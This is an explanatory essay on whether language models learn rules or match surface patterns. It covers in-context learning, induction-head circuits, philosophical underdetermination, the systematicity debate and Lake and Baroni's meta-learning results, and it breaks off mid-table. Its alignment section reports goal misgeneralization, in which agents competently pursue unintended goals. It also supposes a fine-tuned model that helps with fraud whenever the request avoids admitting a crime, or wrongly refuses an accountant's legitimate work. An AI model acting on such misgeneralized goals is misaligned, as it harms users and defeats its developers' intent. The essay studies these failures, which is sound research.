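# Do language models infer rules from examples or match surface patterns, and what follows for alignment

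## What rule induction and surface matching are

Rule induction and surface matching are two ways a language model can get from examples to an answer. In rule induction, the model infers a general relation from the examples, one that applies even to items that share no surface features with them. In surface matching, the model answers by resemblance to the examples in wording, format or frequency. The difference matters for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, because developers teach models good conduct partly through examples. Those examples can cover only a small part of the situations in which people will use a model.

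### Learning from a prompt

A language model continues text. It splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan et al., *PatchLens*, 2026). A model then computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, adds one token to the text and runs again on the longer text.

The model's output depends on its weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how training sets these weights. During pre-training, which takes weeks or months, the model processes billions or trillions of pieces of content, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. Developers then refine the model by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset, or by reinforcement learning, which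 rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones.

A language model's weights stay fixed while people use it, but it can still learn a task from the prompt alone. If someone types "cat -> Katze; owl -> Eule; dog ->", the model continues with "Hund", though nobody mentioned German. Researchers call this in-context learning. Because the weights don't change, the learning doesn't carry over to a new conversation without those examples. Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Illusion or Algorithm?*, used translations like this one and more artificial tasks to investigate what such learning consists of.

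Some of the evidence comes from looking inside models. Most current language models are transformers, networks with a stack of layers. At each position in the text, a transformer keeps a running vector (a long list of numbers), and every layer takes input from it and adds its result to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel between layers. Components called attention heads move information from earlier positions to later ones, and some of them, the induction heads, continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. Researchers use activation patching to learn which internal activity matters for an answer. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter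 runs the Colosseum prompt again, but replaces the activity at one layer and position with that from the same place in the Eiffel Tower run. If the model now answers "Paris", the replaced activity was enough to produce that answer in this context. If it still answers "Rome", the relevant information is somewhere else.

### A scale from copying to inference

Much of the argument over in-context learning has been between two poles. Some researchers hold that models regurgitate what was in their training data, others that models run a symbolic algorithm, a procedure that treats all symbols alike as a computer program does. Niu and colleagues tested Pythia, a family of open models with saved snapshots from different points in training, and found something in between. A scale is therefore more useful than a dichotomy. Take this prompt:

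*lamp river lamp; stone cup stone; glove tree ?*

Most people would probably say "glove". A model could respond in several ways.

| Strategy | What it does with the prompt | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Copying literal tokens | Looks for an earlier "tree" and continues as the text continued there | None, as "tree" is new |
| Copying the latest word | Repeats the word just before the gap | tree |
| Answering by resemblance | Gives a word like the ones that filled this slot before | Perhaps "stone" or "lamp" |
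| Recognising a known task | Picks out a pattern familiar from training text, in which a group ends as it began | glove |
| Combining known operations | Splits the text at the semicolons, takes the first word of the group, repeats it | glove |
| Inferring a new rule | Works out from these examples alone that the third word equals the first | glove |

Literal copying is already somewhat general, since it works on any token. It belongs at the surface end because it needs a token to repeat. At the point that matters in the lamp prompt, the role "first word of the group" recurs, but different words fill it, so no token repeats.

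To test copying, Niu and colleagues gave the models a random string of tokens followed by a target token, then some random filler, then the same string again. The correct continuation was the target. Such strings are unlikely to appear in training data, so memory of the text cannot explain success, and the models picked up the patterns. However, they did worse when the strings consisted of rarer tokens, whereas a program that copies by position would do equally well with common and rare ones. Even this simple task showed a mixture of general procedure and sensitivity to frequency, so there is little reason to expect a model to sit at the same point on the scale for every task.

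Higher up, the question becomes where the rule comes from. *What Do Language Models Learn in Context?* (2024) puts this precisely by treating the task, τ, as a hidden variable that the model estimates from the examples:

$$p(\text{answer} \mid \text{examples}, \text{question}) = \sum_{\tau} p(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}, \tau)\; p(\tau \mid \text{examples})$$

The model weights each candidate task by how probable it is given the examples, then combines the answers those tasks would give. Three hypotheses differ on which tasks this works for. Under "task selection", it works only for the finite set of tasks that occurred in pre-training. "Structured task selection" adds chains of those tasks, such as translating a word and then capitalizing it. "Meta-learning" also includes some tasks that pre-training did not contain at all.

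There is decent evidence for chaining. *Beyond Prediction* (2026), a survey of this literature, cites the 2024 work as evidence that models compose task components they learned earlier. *A Theory of Emergent In-Context Learning as Implicit Structure Induction* (2023) suggests they do so because ordinary text is full of combined operations. The paper derives a mathematical bound showing how in-context learning can arise from plain next-token prediction when the training text has enough of this structure. But according to *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025), a model has to recognise that a task is a composition and match its skills to the right steps. In the paper's analysis, the error of a learner that treats the whole chain as a single task grows linearly with the number of steps.

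For the top of the scale, *Beyond Prediction* cites 2022 experiments in which Garg and colleagues trained transformers on synthetic data. The models then learned unseen functions, including linear functions and decision trees, from examples in the prompt. This is a fairly clean case of inferring something new, although the models had been trained on other functions from the same families.

Three rows of the table end in "glove", so the right answer does not reveal the strategy behind it. Philosophers have met the same problem with human speakers. In *From Frege to ChatGPT*, Russin, Williams and colleagues (2024) retell Gareth Evans's example of a toy language whose ten names and ten predicates make a hundred sentences. One speaker might know a separate axiom for each sentence, while another might know the twenty word meanings and a way of combining them. Both handle all hundred sentences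 perfectly. The difference shows when someone introduces a new name, "z", in the sentence "Fz", because a speaker who combines parts will immediately understand "z" with the other predicates, as in "Gz" and "Hz". Evans's test bears on a long dispute over whether neural networks can combine parts this way. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn gave the dispute its classic form in 1988, when they argued that nothing in a network's design guarantees this ability.

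The lamp prompt can similarly be tested with invented words. If a model completes "blicket wug" with "blicket", similarity of meaning cannot explain it, because the words have no meaning. The model could still be recognising a familiar pattern rather than inferring a new one, since plenty of ordinary text ends as it began. To distinguish the two, an experimenter needs a relation absent from the training data. Niu and colleagues point out that with billions or trillions of tokens, nobody can be completely sure a relation is absent, even with full access to the dataset.

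### Why examples never settle which rule

Even if a model infers a rule from the lamp examples, the rule may not be "repeat the first word". "Repeat the word two places back" fits them just as well, and you need a longer group to tell the two rules apart. After "glove tree nail", the first rule gives "glove" and the second gives "tree". "Repeat whichever thing does not hold water" also fits the examples, since rivers and cups hold water and lamps and stones do not.

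Nelson Goodman, an American philosopher, showed in the 1950s that this problem is general. Suppose that every emerald anyone has examined before some time *t* was green. Goodman invented the predicate "grue", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* defines as follows: a thing is grue if it is examined before *t* and is green, or if it is not examined before *t* and is blue. Every emerald examined before *t* was therefore both green and grue, so the evidence supports "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally. But the first emerald examined after *t* would be green under one hypothesis and blue under the other. There are infinitely many predicates of this kind.

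Goodman argued that we can't reject "grue" as artificial just because its definition mentions a time, since that depends on the language we start from. Suppose "bleen" means blue if examined before *t* and green otherwise. People who had grown up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before *t*, and bleen otherwise", so "green" would seem artificial to them. Goodman's own solution was entrenchment, the idea that people extend "green" to new cases because they have done so many times before. This describes how people choose among rules but doesn't show that the evidence favours one.

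Saul Kripke turned a related puzzle on the rules that people take themselves to be following. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), someone who has never added numbers as large as 57 works out 68 + 57 and gets 125. A sceptic replies that the correct answer is 5, because by "plus" this person has always meant "quus":

$$x \text{ quus } y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x, y < 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

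Every sum the person has ever done fits both plus and quus. Appealing to a general instruction in the person's mind does not help, because the sceptic can give the instruction a deviant reading too. Nor does appealing to a disposition to answer with the sum, because the sceptic can redefine quus to differ from plus only for numbers too large for the person to have any disposition to add. Kripke also rejected the reply that addition is the simpler hypothesis. He called the conclusion that nobody means anything "insane and intolerable", and philosophers still dispute how much follows about meaning.

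For language models, we need only the modest part of these arguments, which is that any finite set of examples fits many rules. Even when the evidence favours rule induction over surface matching, we still have to ask which rule the model inferred. We can make progress on this in practice, because each new case where two candidate rules give different answers counts against one of them, and most of the infinitely many rules that remain are of no interest.

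Some of the rival rules are ordinary, however. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, gave Gopher, a 280-billion-weight model from the AI laboratory DeepMind, ten sample dialogues about expressions such as "j + o − 6". In each, the computer asked the user for the unknown values and then gave the answer. Every expression had exactly two unknowns. Gopher also handled expressions with one or three unknowns, so it was not just copying the layout of the examples. But given "6 + 2", it asked "What's 6?" The dialogues fitted both "ask for whatever is unknown" and "ask at least one question before answering". Gopher's behaviour was consistent with the second rule, even though the prompt included an instruction to give the value once all variables were known. Gopher is an old model, and current ones would probably not make this mistake, but the examples they were given would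 still fit both rules.

### Two predictions for alignment

Suppose developers fine-tune a model on conversations in which it declines to help with fraud. If the model matches surface patterns, it declines requests that look like the ones in training, but it may help with the same fraud when the request comes in an unfamiliar format or halfway through a long technical task. It may also refuse to help an accountant detect fraud, because that request uses the same vocabulary.

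If the model infers a rule, it applies that rule wherever the rule covers the case, even if the developers intended a different one. The same training conversations may fit both "do not help anyone deceive others" and "decline when the user admits to a crime". A model that inferred the second rule would help with fraud as long as the user did not admit to a crime.

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a system learns an unintended rule of behavior and follows it competently. The standard example comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021), which describes an agent trained on CoinRun, a video game in which it dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. When the experimenters put the coin elsewhere, the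 agent generally ignored it and ran to the end, still dodging capably. In a maze experiment, an agent that had learned to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and it chose the gem in 89% of the 102 trials that counted. Its training was compatible with seeking either lines or yellow things, so whether the choice was wrong depends on which of these the experimenters had wanted.

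Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization without reference to rewards, so the definition also covers a case like Gopher's. The system can do what its designers intended, but its behaviour in a new setting fits a different goal that was also consistent with its training. The definition doesn't require the system to have a desire or an inner representation of the goal. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls the underlying condition goal-environment ambiguity, and proves that training an agent in an environment with this ambiguity can lead to goal misgeneralization.

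Langosco and colleagues contrast competent pursuit of a wrong goal with failures of capability, in which an agent does nothing sensible in a new environment. They consider the competent failure more dangerous because the agent can use its skills to bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes. Surface matching can also occur in a competent model. For example, a model whose refusals do not carry over to a new format may carry out the harmful request very well. Greater competence does not correct a wrong goal, either. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes an agent that plans with an internal model of the world and an estimate of reward. A better model of the world should reduce the agent's mistakes, but if the estimate of reward is skewed, it may also make the agent better at pursuing the wrong goal.

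A neural network's inductive bias, the tendency of its design and training procedure to favour some solutions over others, plays the part of entrenchment. Shah and colleagues add that chance also affects which solution the network learns, for example through the random starting values of its weights. Langosco and colleagues expect networks to favour stand-in goals that are simpler than the intended one or that bring more frequent reward. They also found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels made the agent much better at pursuing it. The layout of the levels already varied, but that had not been enough because the coin was always in the same place.

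An agent can learn the wrong goal even when its training contains information that separates that goal from the right one. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples and to pick up shields for protection against monsters, in episodes so short that monsters were nearly always present. Only apples earned reward, which gave the agent enough information to tell the goals apart. In longer episodes, it kept gathering shields at the expense of apples after the monsters were gone. Training on longer episodes, where a preference for shields reduced its reward, fixed the problem. Adding examples that penalise a rival goal requires someone to think of that goal first. This was easy in CoinRun because the experimenters had built in the ambiguity themselves.

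## A network trained to be systematic, and where it fails

Developers cannot think of every rival rule in advance. This would matter less if correct behaviour with one arrangement of familiar parts guaranteed correct behaviour with the others. In 1988 Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that human minds provide this guarantee and neural networks do not. In 2023 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni reported answering this argument by training an ordinary network to recombine what it learns. Two groups have since tested that network more widely and found large gaps.

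### The argument from systematicity

The philosopher Fodor and the cognitive scientist Pylyshyn argued against connectionism, the theory that the mind is a network of simple units that pass activity to each other through weighted connections. They defended what they called the classical theory, which holds that thinking consists of operations on structured strings of symbols, much as in a computer program.

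Fodor and Pylyshyn begin their argument in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* by observing that you don't meet native speakers of English who can say that John loves the girl but don't know how to say that the girl loves John. They call this systematicity: the ability to understand or produce some sentences goes together with the ability to understand or produce certain others. Knowledge of a language could in principle be different. Someone who memorises parts of a phrase book might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's. Vocabulary, unlike grammar, really is like this, since a person can know the word "cat" without knowing what a deciduous conifer is.

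The classical explanation is that sentences have parts. Anyone who knows that "John" and "the girl" are noun phrases, and that a noun phrase, a verb and a noun phrase make a sentence, can understand every such arrangement of them. Fodor and Pylyshyn extend the point to thought, because people who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. The simplest explanation is that the two thoughts consist of the same mental symbols in a different order. Fodor and Pylyshyn expect the same of animals. Otherwise it would be common to find animals that can learn to pick the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle, but not the one in which the triangle is larger.

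Inference works the same way. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (Goodale and Mascarenhas, 2026) gives the example of "Ann introduced Bill to Claire", which a symbol system can store as I(a, b, c). To conclude that someone introduced Bill to Claire, the system replaces a with a variable. This operation depends on the symbol's position, not on whom it names, so it also works for sentences about Dan and Ed.

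Fodor and Pylyshyn argue that a network's representations have no such parts. They consider a network in which one unit stands for "P and Q and R" and another for "P and Q". The labels are only for the reader. The units themselves have nothing in common, and each needs its own connection to the unit for P before the network can infer P from it. It is therefore as easy to build a mind with gaps in what it can infer as one without. For example, a mind could conclude "John went to the store" from a premise about two or four people, but not from one about three. Fodor and Pylyshyn call minds made up of unconnected abilities "punctate". They argue that we don't find any, and that this would be a mystery if the connectionist theory were true.

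They did not claim that networks can't behave systematically. A network can run a symbol system, as a computer's circuits run a program, and they had no objection to connectionism as a theory of how the brain does this. McLaughlin sets out the resulting dilemma in *Systematicity redux* (2009). If connectionism can't explain the systematicity of thought, it fails as a theory of how minds are organised. If it explains systematicity by implementing a system of mental symbols, it offers no alternative to the classical theory.

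### Behaviour and explanation

Paul Smolensky, a cognitive scientist, replied that networks can have constituent structure. He thought Fodor and Pylyshyn had overlooked it because they paid too little attention to distributed representation, in which a concept is a pattern of activity over many units. Smolensky, in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, gave an exact method. Each role in a sentence gets a vector, and so does each thing that can fill a role. The network multiplies every number in the role's vector by every number in the filler's vector, then adds up the resulting grids:

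$$\text{John loves the girl} = \mathbf{r}_{\text{lover}} \otimes \mathbf{j} + \mathbf{r}_{\text{loved}} \otimes \mathbf{g}$$

Swapping **j** and **g** gives a different sum, so the sum encodes who loves whom. The network can also recover **j** and **g** from it. Suppose the role vectors are (0.6, 0.8) for the lover and (−0.8, 0.6) for the loved one, which are at right angles and have length one. The grid then has two rows, 0.6**j** − 0.8**g** and 0.8**j** + 0.6**g**. To find the lover, the network adds 0.6 times the first row to 0.8 times the second. The **g** terms cancel, leaving **j**. Both rows mix **j** with **g**, unlike a written sentence, where "John" has its own position.

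Fodor and McLaughlin (1991), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity*, answered that this is not enough. Smolensky had shown how a network could be systematic, but the challenge was to explain why systematicity is a law that holds for all minds. The tensor method allows a network that can represent John loving the girl but not the girl loving John. They also doubted that **j** could explain anything, because no part of the network's state in the mixed grid is **j**, whereas each word of a written sentence is on the page and can have effects. Fodor (1997), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, rejected a later version of Smolensky's solution in which the vectors encode classical tree structures.

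The philosopher David Chalmers thought the 1988 argument proved too much. In *Connectionism and compositionality* (1993), he notes that it begins with networks in which each unit stands for one concept, then extends the conclusion to networks that spread concepts over many units. The conclusion then covers every possible network, including those built to run a symbol system, which everyone agrees can handle structured meanings. Fodor and Pylyshyn treat these as an exception, but nothing in the argument exempts them. Chalmers compares this to a scientist who proves that life could not arise on any planet and then makes an exception for Earth. The weak step is the extension to distributed representation. If "John" always activates the same units in the same way, the two sentences about John and the girl come out identical. They can differ if the pattern for "John" varies with its role, as it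 does in Smolensky's method.

Chalmers's objection shows that the argument doesn't rule out systematic networks, but it doesn't answer the demand for an explanation. That demand is fair, although the classical theory doesn't fully meet it either. Goodale and Mascarenhas, who side with Fodor and Pylyshyn, point out that a symbol system could have a rule that lets *a* appear only in first position. Such a system would have gaps, so classical systems are systematic only by default, in the sense that making them unsystematic takes extra rules. By that standard, connectionists would have a good answer if some ordinary training method reliably made networks systematic. Woydt, Wüst and colleagues, who are also critics of the networks, accept this in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025). They write that one systematic network would not contradict the 1988 argument, but a method that reliably produced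 such networks would.

Correct behaviour alone doesn't show whether a system has inferred a rule or is matching patterns, as with Evans's toy language. Goodale and Mascarenhas use a smaller language, with only four sentences, and add that a list of the sentences doesn't explain why every speaker should have all four and not three. In practice, someone who tests a system on four cases and finds all four correct can predict a fifth only if they know why the system got all four right rather than only some.

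### A hundred thousand small languages

In 2018, Lake and Baroni published SCAN, a test in which a network translates commands such as "walk twice" into actions such as WALK WALK. In one version, the verb "jump" appears only by itself in training, and the test uses it in combinations like "jump around right twice". The networks of the time did badly. *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (Lake and Baroni, 2023) repeated the test with a transformer trained in the usual way. The transformer made no errors on ordinary test commands but got 99.27% of the "jump" commands wrong.

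Their new method, meta-learning for compositionality, changes how the network is trained but not its architecture. They trained a standard transformer with about 1.4 million weights, far fewer than most language models have, on 100,000 episodes. Each episode uses a different small language, with invented words that stand for sequences of coloured circles. A random procedure generates the grammar by picking four words to name colours and three to act as functions that repeat or rearrange the colours that neighbouring words stand for. The network receives up to 14 study examples from this language and a query, and has to produce the right colours for the query.

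Because "dax" can mean yellow in one episode and "repeat twice" in another, memorising word meanings doesn't help. The network improves only by learning to work out meanings from the examples it is given. Lake and Baroni froze the weights after training and tested the network on new languages, so it was then doing in-context learning. Goodale and Mascarenhas note the resemblance to a large language model.

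The main test used a grammar that Lake and Baroni had kept out of training, the "gold grammar". In one assignment of words to meanings, "dax" is yellow, "fep" is red, "blicket" is pink and "gazzer" is green. The study examples show each of these alone and then introduce three functions:

| Word | What it does | Study examples |
|---|---|---|
| wif | Repeats the colour before it three times | blicket wif → pink pink pink; dax wif → yellow yellow yellow |
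| zup | Puts the colour after it between two copies of the colour before it | blicket zup fep → pink red pink; fep zup dax → red yellow red |
| kiki | Gives what comes after it first, then what comes before it | blicket kiki fep → red pink; dax kiki blicket → pink yellow |

The last four examples combine functions. For instance, "blicket kiki fep wif" gives red red red pink, so "wif" applies to "fep" first, and "kiki" then swaps the two sides.

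In the query "gazzer zup fep kiki dax wif", "kiki" applies last, so it divides the query into "gazzer zup fep" and "dax wif". The left side is green red green, and the right side is yellow yellow yellow. "Kiki" puts the right side first, so the answer is yellow yellow yellow green red green. No study example has "gazzer" next to a function, and none has an output longer than four colours. A solver that looked for the most similar example and changed a colour would get this wrong.

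Lake and Baroni gave the same kind of test to 25 people recruited online, after excluding five others who failed attention checks. The participants learned the functions in stages, with the examples still on screen, and 80.7% of their answers were exactly right. On outputs longer than any they had studied, 72.5% were right. Guessing would succeed less than 3% of the time even on the shortest answers. About a quarter of the mistakes came from treating each word, including the functions, as the name of a single colour.

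The best network got every answer right, and an average training run reached 92.9%. A transformer trained in the usual way on only the 14 study examples got nothing right in ten attempts. Lake and Baroni also wanted their network to make human mistakes, so in a fifth of the training cases they replaced the correct answer with one produced by typical human errors. Of the answers sampled from this network, 82.4% were correct, close to the human figure. They had set the proportion of errors to fit the human data, so the match in overall accuracy is less impressive.

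Lake and Baroni also tested GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, and report a best score of 58% in the paper's supplement. They got this score by putting all ten queries in one prompt and sorting the examples and queries by output length, which gave some information about how long the answers should be. With a separate prompt for each query, accuracy fell to 39%. With everything in random order, it fell to 14%, and adding five worked practice episodes never raised it above 33%. The order of the examples should hardly affect a solver that had inferred the rules, so the drop to 14% is stronger evidence against rule induction than the 58% is for it.

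That result dates from early 2023 and is a poor guide to current models. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* takes a more favourable view, finding that in-context learning can reproduce the way people recombined rules in an earlier experiment. A network can acquire this skill from training on many related tasks, as Lake and Baroni's did, but the skill also emerges in large language models from ordinary training on text.

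### Where it breaks down

Lake and Baroni reported that on SCAN, their method cut the error rate for "jump" from 99.27% to 0.22%, but the network got every answer wrong when the test required longer outputs than those in training. It also failed completely on the new sentence structures in COGS, a similar test in which a network translates English sentences into logical notation. They concluded that the network can handle a new language if it is like the languages in training, and that meta-learning alone won't make an ordinary network generalize further.

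Goodale and Mascarenhas found that Lake and Baroni's network has trouble even with languages like those in its training. They took the version trained only on correct answers, which had the best accuracy, and kept the study examples of the gold grammar. They generated 100 random queries and ran each with every possible assignment of words to colours. The network answered 51 queries correctly under all assignments, 25 under none, and 24 under only some.

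One of the failures involves a query that differs by one word from "gazzer zup gazzer kiki gazzer wif", which Lake and Baroni's network answered correctly in the original test. Goodale and Mascarenhas changed the first "gazzer" to "dax", which should give green green green yellow green yellow. Across 4,320 assignments, the network got this right 46% of the time. In another 24% of cases, it gave the answer you would get by applying "zup" to everything after it, a grouping the study examples don't support. The remaining 30% of answers didn't fit any reading of the query.

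Every colour word in the original query is "gazzer", so the correct grouping and the wrong one both give six greens, and the network could have passed without grouping the words correctly. This makes the contrast with that query a little less damning than it looks, but it also makes the original success weaker evidence of systematicity than it appeared.

Lake suggested to Goodale and Mascarenhas that they shuffle the study examples, in case one particular order had caused the network's errors. Shuffling raised accuracy on the altered query from 46% to 64%. But the improvement also showed that the order of the examples mattered, as it had for GPT-4.

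The choice of colours made a difference too, though it should be as irrelevant as whether English speakers say "sofa" or "chesterfield". Accuracy on the altered query depended on which colour the study examples showed only by itself, the role that green plays above:

| Colour shown only by itself | Correct, fixed order of examples | Correct, shuffled order |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 62% | 73% |
| Blue | 56% | 60% |
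| Red | 54% | 76% |
| Purple | 50% | 69% |
| Pink | 38% | 67% |
| Yellow | 16% | 41% |

A procedure that worked the same way for any colour a word might name would give the same figure in every row. What the network has learned works with every colour some of the time, but it works better with some colours than with others.

The last group of failures involves rules slightly different from those in training. Lake and Baroni's training grammars contained only functions that produced between two and eight colours. Goodale and Mascarenhas replaced "repeat three times" with "repeat *n* times" and found that the network could not learn the rule for *n* = 9 or *n* = 1. Within the training range, accuracy fell as *n* grew, in line with the lower frequency of longer rules in training. Outside it, the network failed even when the prompt already contained the query and its answer, so that it only had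 to copy the answer.

The failure at length one can't be blamed on unfamiliar output length, as the failure at nine might be, because the network regularly gave single colours as the meanings of single words. Goodale and Mascarenhas also trained new networks with different mixtures of rules. A network trained without rules of length four could not reliably learn them afterwards, even though its training included lengths three and five. When Goodale and Mascarenhas made all lengths from two to eight equally common, the resulting network struggled to generalise at all, although more variety in training often helps networks generalise.

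Despite these results, the network can infer some rules it hasn't seen before. In a test in Lake and Baroni's supplement, it correctly applied 26 rules that had not occurred in training more than 99% of the time. All 26 produced eight colours, a length that training had covered, and differed from the familiar rules only in the arrangement of the colours. On the scale from copying to inference, this puts the network above recognising known tasks, but only for new rules of a familiar kind.

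Woydt and colleagues looked at the 200 languages that Lake and Baroni had set aside to check the network during training. Ignoring the names of the functions and the assignment of colours, 179 of them use a combination of functions that had already occurred in the training languages. The network could score well on those 179 by recognising a familiar combination and working out which word goes with which function. This objection does not apply in the same way to the gold grammar, because Lake and Baroni made sure that no training language matched it even with its labels changed, although its separate parts were all familiar.

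Even with so much overlap, the network did badly on some of these languages. Woydt and colleagues found success rates of 41%, 52% and 54% on the three worst. In the language with the 41% rate, one word meant "twice" and another "thrice", and the network kept treating the first as if it were the second. The only study example with the word for "twice" also contained the word for "thrice", so the network had to learn "thrice" from the other examples to work out what "twice" meant. Judging by its file name, this was the network trained with human errors, which would account for some mistakes but not this one, because those errors consisted of reading each word as one colour or mixing up a function's two arguments.

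### Whether human error is a defence

People got about a fifth of the answers wrong, so it may seem unfair to expect perfection from a network. Lake and Baroni argue that people are not purely algebraic machines and that a good model of the mind should share their biases. This is a reasonable point about psychology, but it doesn't fully answer Goodale and Mascarenhas, because nobody has tested people on the 25 queries that the network always failed. Goodale and Mascarenhas strongly suspect, probably rightly, that people would do better, and they would be astonished if someone who had learned "three times" and "five times" could not learn "four times".

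In an extra experiment, Lake and Baroni tested people and the network on an unfamiliar kind of problem. They showed 22 people a few study examples and asked them to guess the meaning of something new, such as what "zup" means if "dax" means red. Most people assume that a new word has a new meaning, but they relaxed this assumption when other examples contradicted it or when there were many colours to choose from. Their answers followed it 68.2% of the time. A network trained on the earlier human data followed it in 98.0% of its answers, whatever the other examples showed. When Lake and Baroni then trained a network on people's answers from this experiment, it followed the assumption 68.6% of the time. The network makes human errors in situations where it has had human errors to learn from, which gives little reason to expect human-like behaviour elsewhere.

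The kind of error a system makes also matters. Woydt and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which come from consistently applying a mistaken assumption, from erratic ones. Someone who thinks that "zup" applies to everything after it will be wrong in a predictable way, and a single correction may fix all their answers. Many of the human errors were systematic. The network made some systematic errors too, but its answer to the same query could change with the colours or the order of the examples, so correcting it on one case gives little assurance about the next.

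Linguists often separate competence, what a speaker knows, from performance, what the speaker does on a given occasion. Goodale and Mascarenhas accept that a systematic mind can slip. Someone who once had a bad experience with a man called Bill might stumble over a sentence about him and still know how such sentences work. A defender of the network could explain its failure on yellow in the same way. But Goodale and Mascarenhas tested the version trained without human errors, which was the best candidate for pure competence. To support the defence, someone would have to find a systematic procedure inside the network and show what interferes with it. That would require tracing the network's internal activity, as researchers have done for circuits that handle variables in language models.

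## Completing an ABA pattern with a circuit for variables

Researchers have traced a procedure for handling variables inside several language models, on a task much simpler than Lake and Baroni's. In the prompt "lamp river lamp; stone cup stone; glove tree ?", for example, each group follows the pattern ABA, in which the third word repeats the first. In the rival pattern, ABB, the third word repeats the second. A and B are variables that any word can fill, so the words' meanings don't help a model choose between the patterns.

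### An experiment on infants

The task comes from developmental psychology. In 1999 Gary Marcus and colleagues played seven-month-old infants two minutes of three-syllable sequences, such as "ga ti ga" (ABA) for some infants and "ga ti ti" (ABB) for others. The infants then heard both patterns in new syllables, such as "wo fe wo" and "wo fe fe". In the first experiment, 15 of 16 infants listened longer to the unfamiliar pattern, by 40% on average. The infants might only have noticed that ABB contains an immediate repetition and ABA doesn't, so another experiment compared ABB with AAB, which also contains one. In that experiment, all 16 infants listened longer to the unfamiliar pattern.

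Marcus argued that some simple neural networks couldn't do this because they had no way to represent variables. Other researchers answered with networks that reproduced the infants' behaviour, and the dispute was never settled.

The finding about infants is now in serious doubt. Rabagliati, Ferguson and Lew‐Williams (2018), in *The profile of abstract rule learning in infancy*, pooled 63 experiments with 1,318 infants and described the findings as messy and occasionally contradictory. Visser, Geambasu and colleagues (2026), in *ManyBabies 3*, then repeated the experiment across thirty laboratories and reported that 650 infants listened about equally long to both patterns. Their data were about 30 times more probable if there was no effect than if there was one. They used new syllables, but Geambașu, Spit and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness of the rule‐learning effect in 7‐month‐old infants*,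 had already tested Dutch infants with the original ones and, according to Visser and colleagues, also found no effect.

ABA problems made of random words are still a good test of abstraction in a language model, but a model that solves them isn't necessarily matching an ability that infants have.

### How an ordinary induction head copies

At each position in the text, an attention head computes three vectors from the residual stream: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at this and earlier positions, and the best matches get the most weight. The head then adds up the values in proportion to these weights. Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025), in *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, write the output at position *i* as

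$$\mathbf{z}_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\,\mathbf{v}_j$$

where *a* is the weight and **v** the value. The query and key therefore decide where the information comes from, and the value decides what information it is.

An induction head continues a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. Suppose "San Antonio" appears in a text and "San" appears again later. In an earlier layer, another type of head has already recorded in the residual stream at "Antonio" that the previous word was "San". The induction head's query at the second "San" matches that record, and the head copies "Antonio" forward, making it a more probable next word.

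If the text also mentions San Francisco, a simple induction head gives both cities about equal weight. Saanum and colleagues found that some induction heads in later layers use the wider context to choose between them. These heads also matter for more complicated repeating patterns. When they disabled all the induction heads in two small models, the models predicted such patterns no better than chance.

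Since induction heads were first described, some researchers have suspected that a wide range of in-context learning develops from them. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested this by training a one-billion-parameter model while ignoring its errors on every token that an induction head could have predicted, which was 31.7% of the training text. The model's accuracy at repeating random strings was 66% lower than an ordinary model's, but it could still learn tasks whose answers don't appear in the prompt, such as naming Egypt's capital after seeing the capitals of Greece and China. On 34 such tasks, it averaged 22.1% when the examples never contained the answer, compared with 15.1% for the ordinary model. In-context learning thus doesn't depend entirely on copying, although both models were too small to do these tasks well.

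In an ABA problem the answer is in the prompt, but literal copying doesn't find it. The experiments on language models put a caret after the first and second word of each group, and a line break after the third:

*lamp^river^lamp*
*stone^cup^stone*
*glove^tree^*

The last token is a caret. An induction head at that position would find the earlier carets and copy the words that followed them, which are "river", "lamp", "cup", "stone" and "tree". The correct answer, "glove", has never followed a caret because it comes at the start of its line.

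### Three stages

In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) gave such prompts to Llama-3.1 70B, an open model that Meta released in 2024. They chose the words at random and never used the same word in two examples. After two examples, the model completed the third group correctly 95% of the time. They proposed that it does so in three stages, each with its own attention heads.

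| Heads | Where they act | What they do with the lamp prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction heads | Early layers, at the third word of each example | Match the second "lamp" to the first and record that the match was in first place, which amounts to labelling it A |
| Symbolic induction heads | Middle layers, at the gap | Collect the label from the third word of each example and predict A for the gap |
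| Retrieval heads | Late layers, at the gap | Find the word labelled A in the unfinished line and copy it, giving "glove" |

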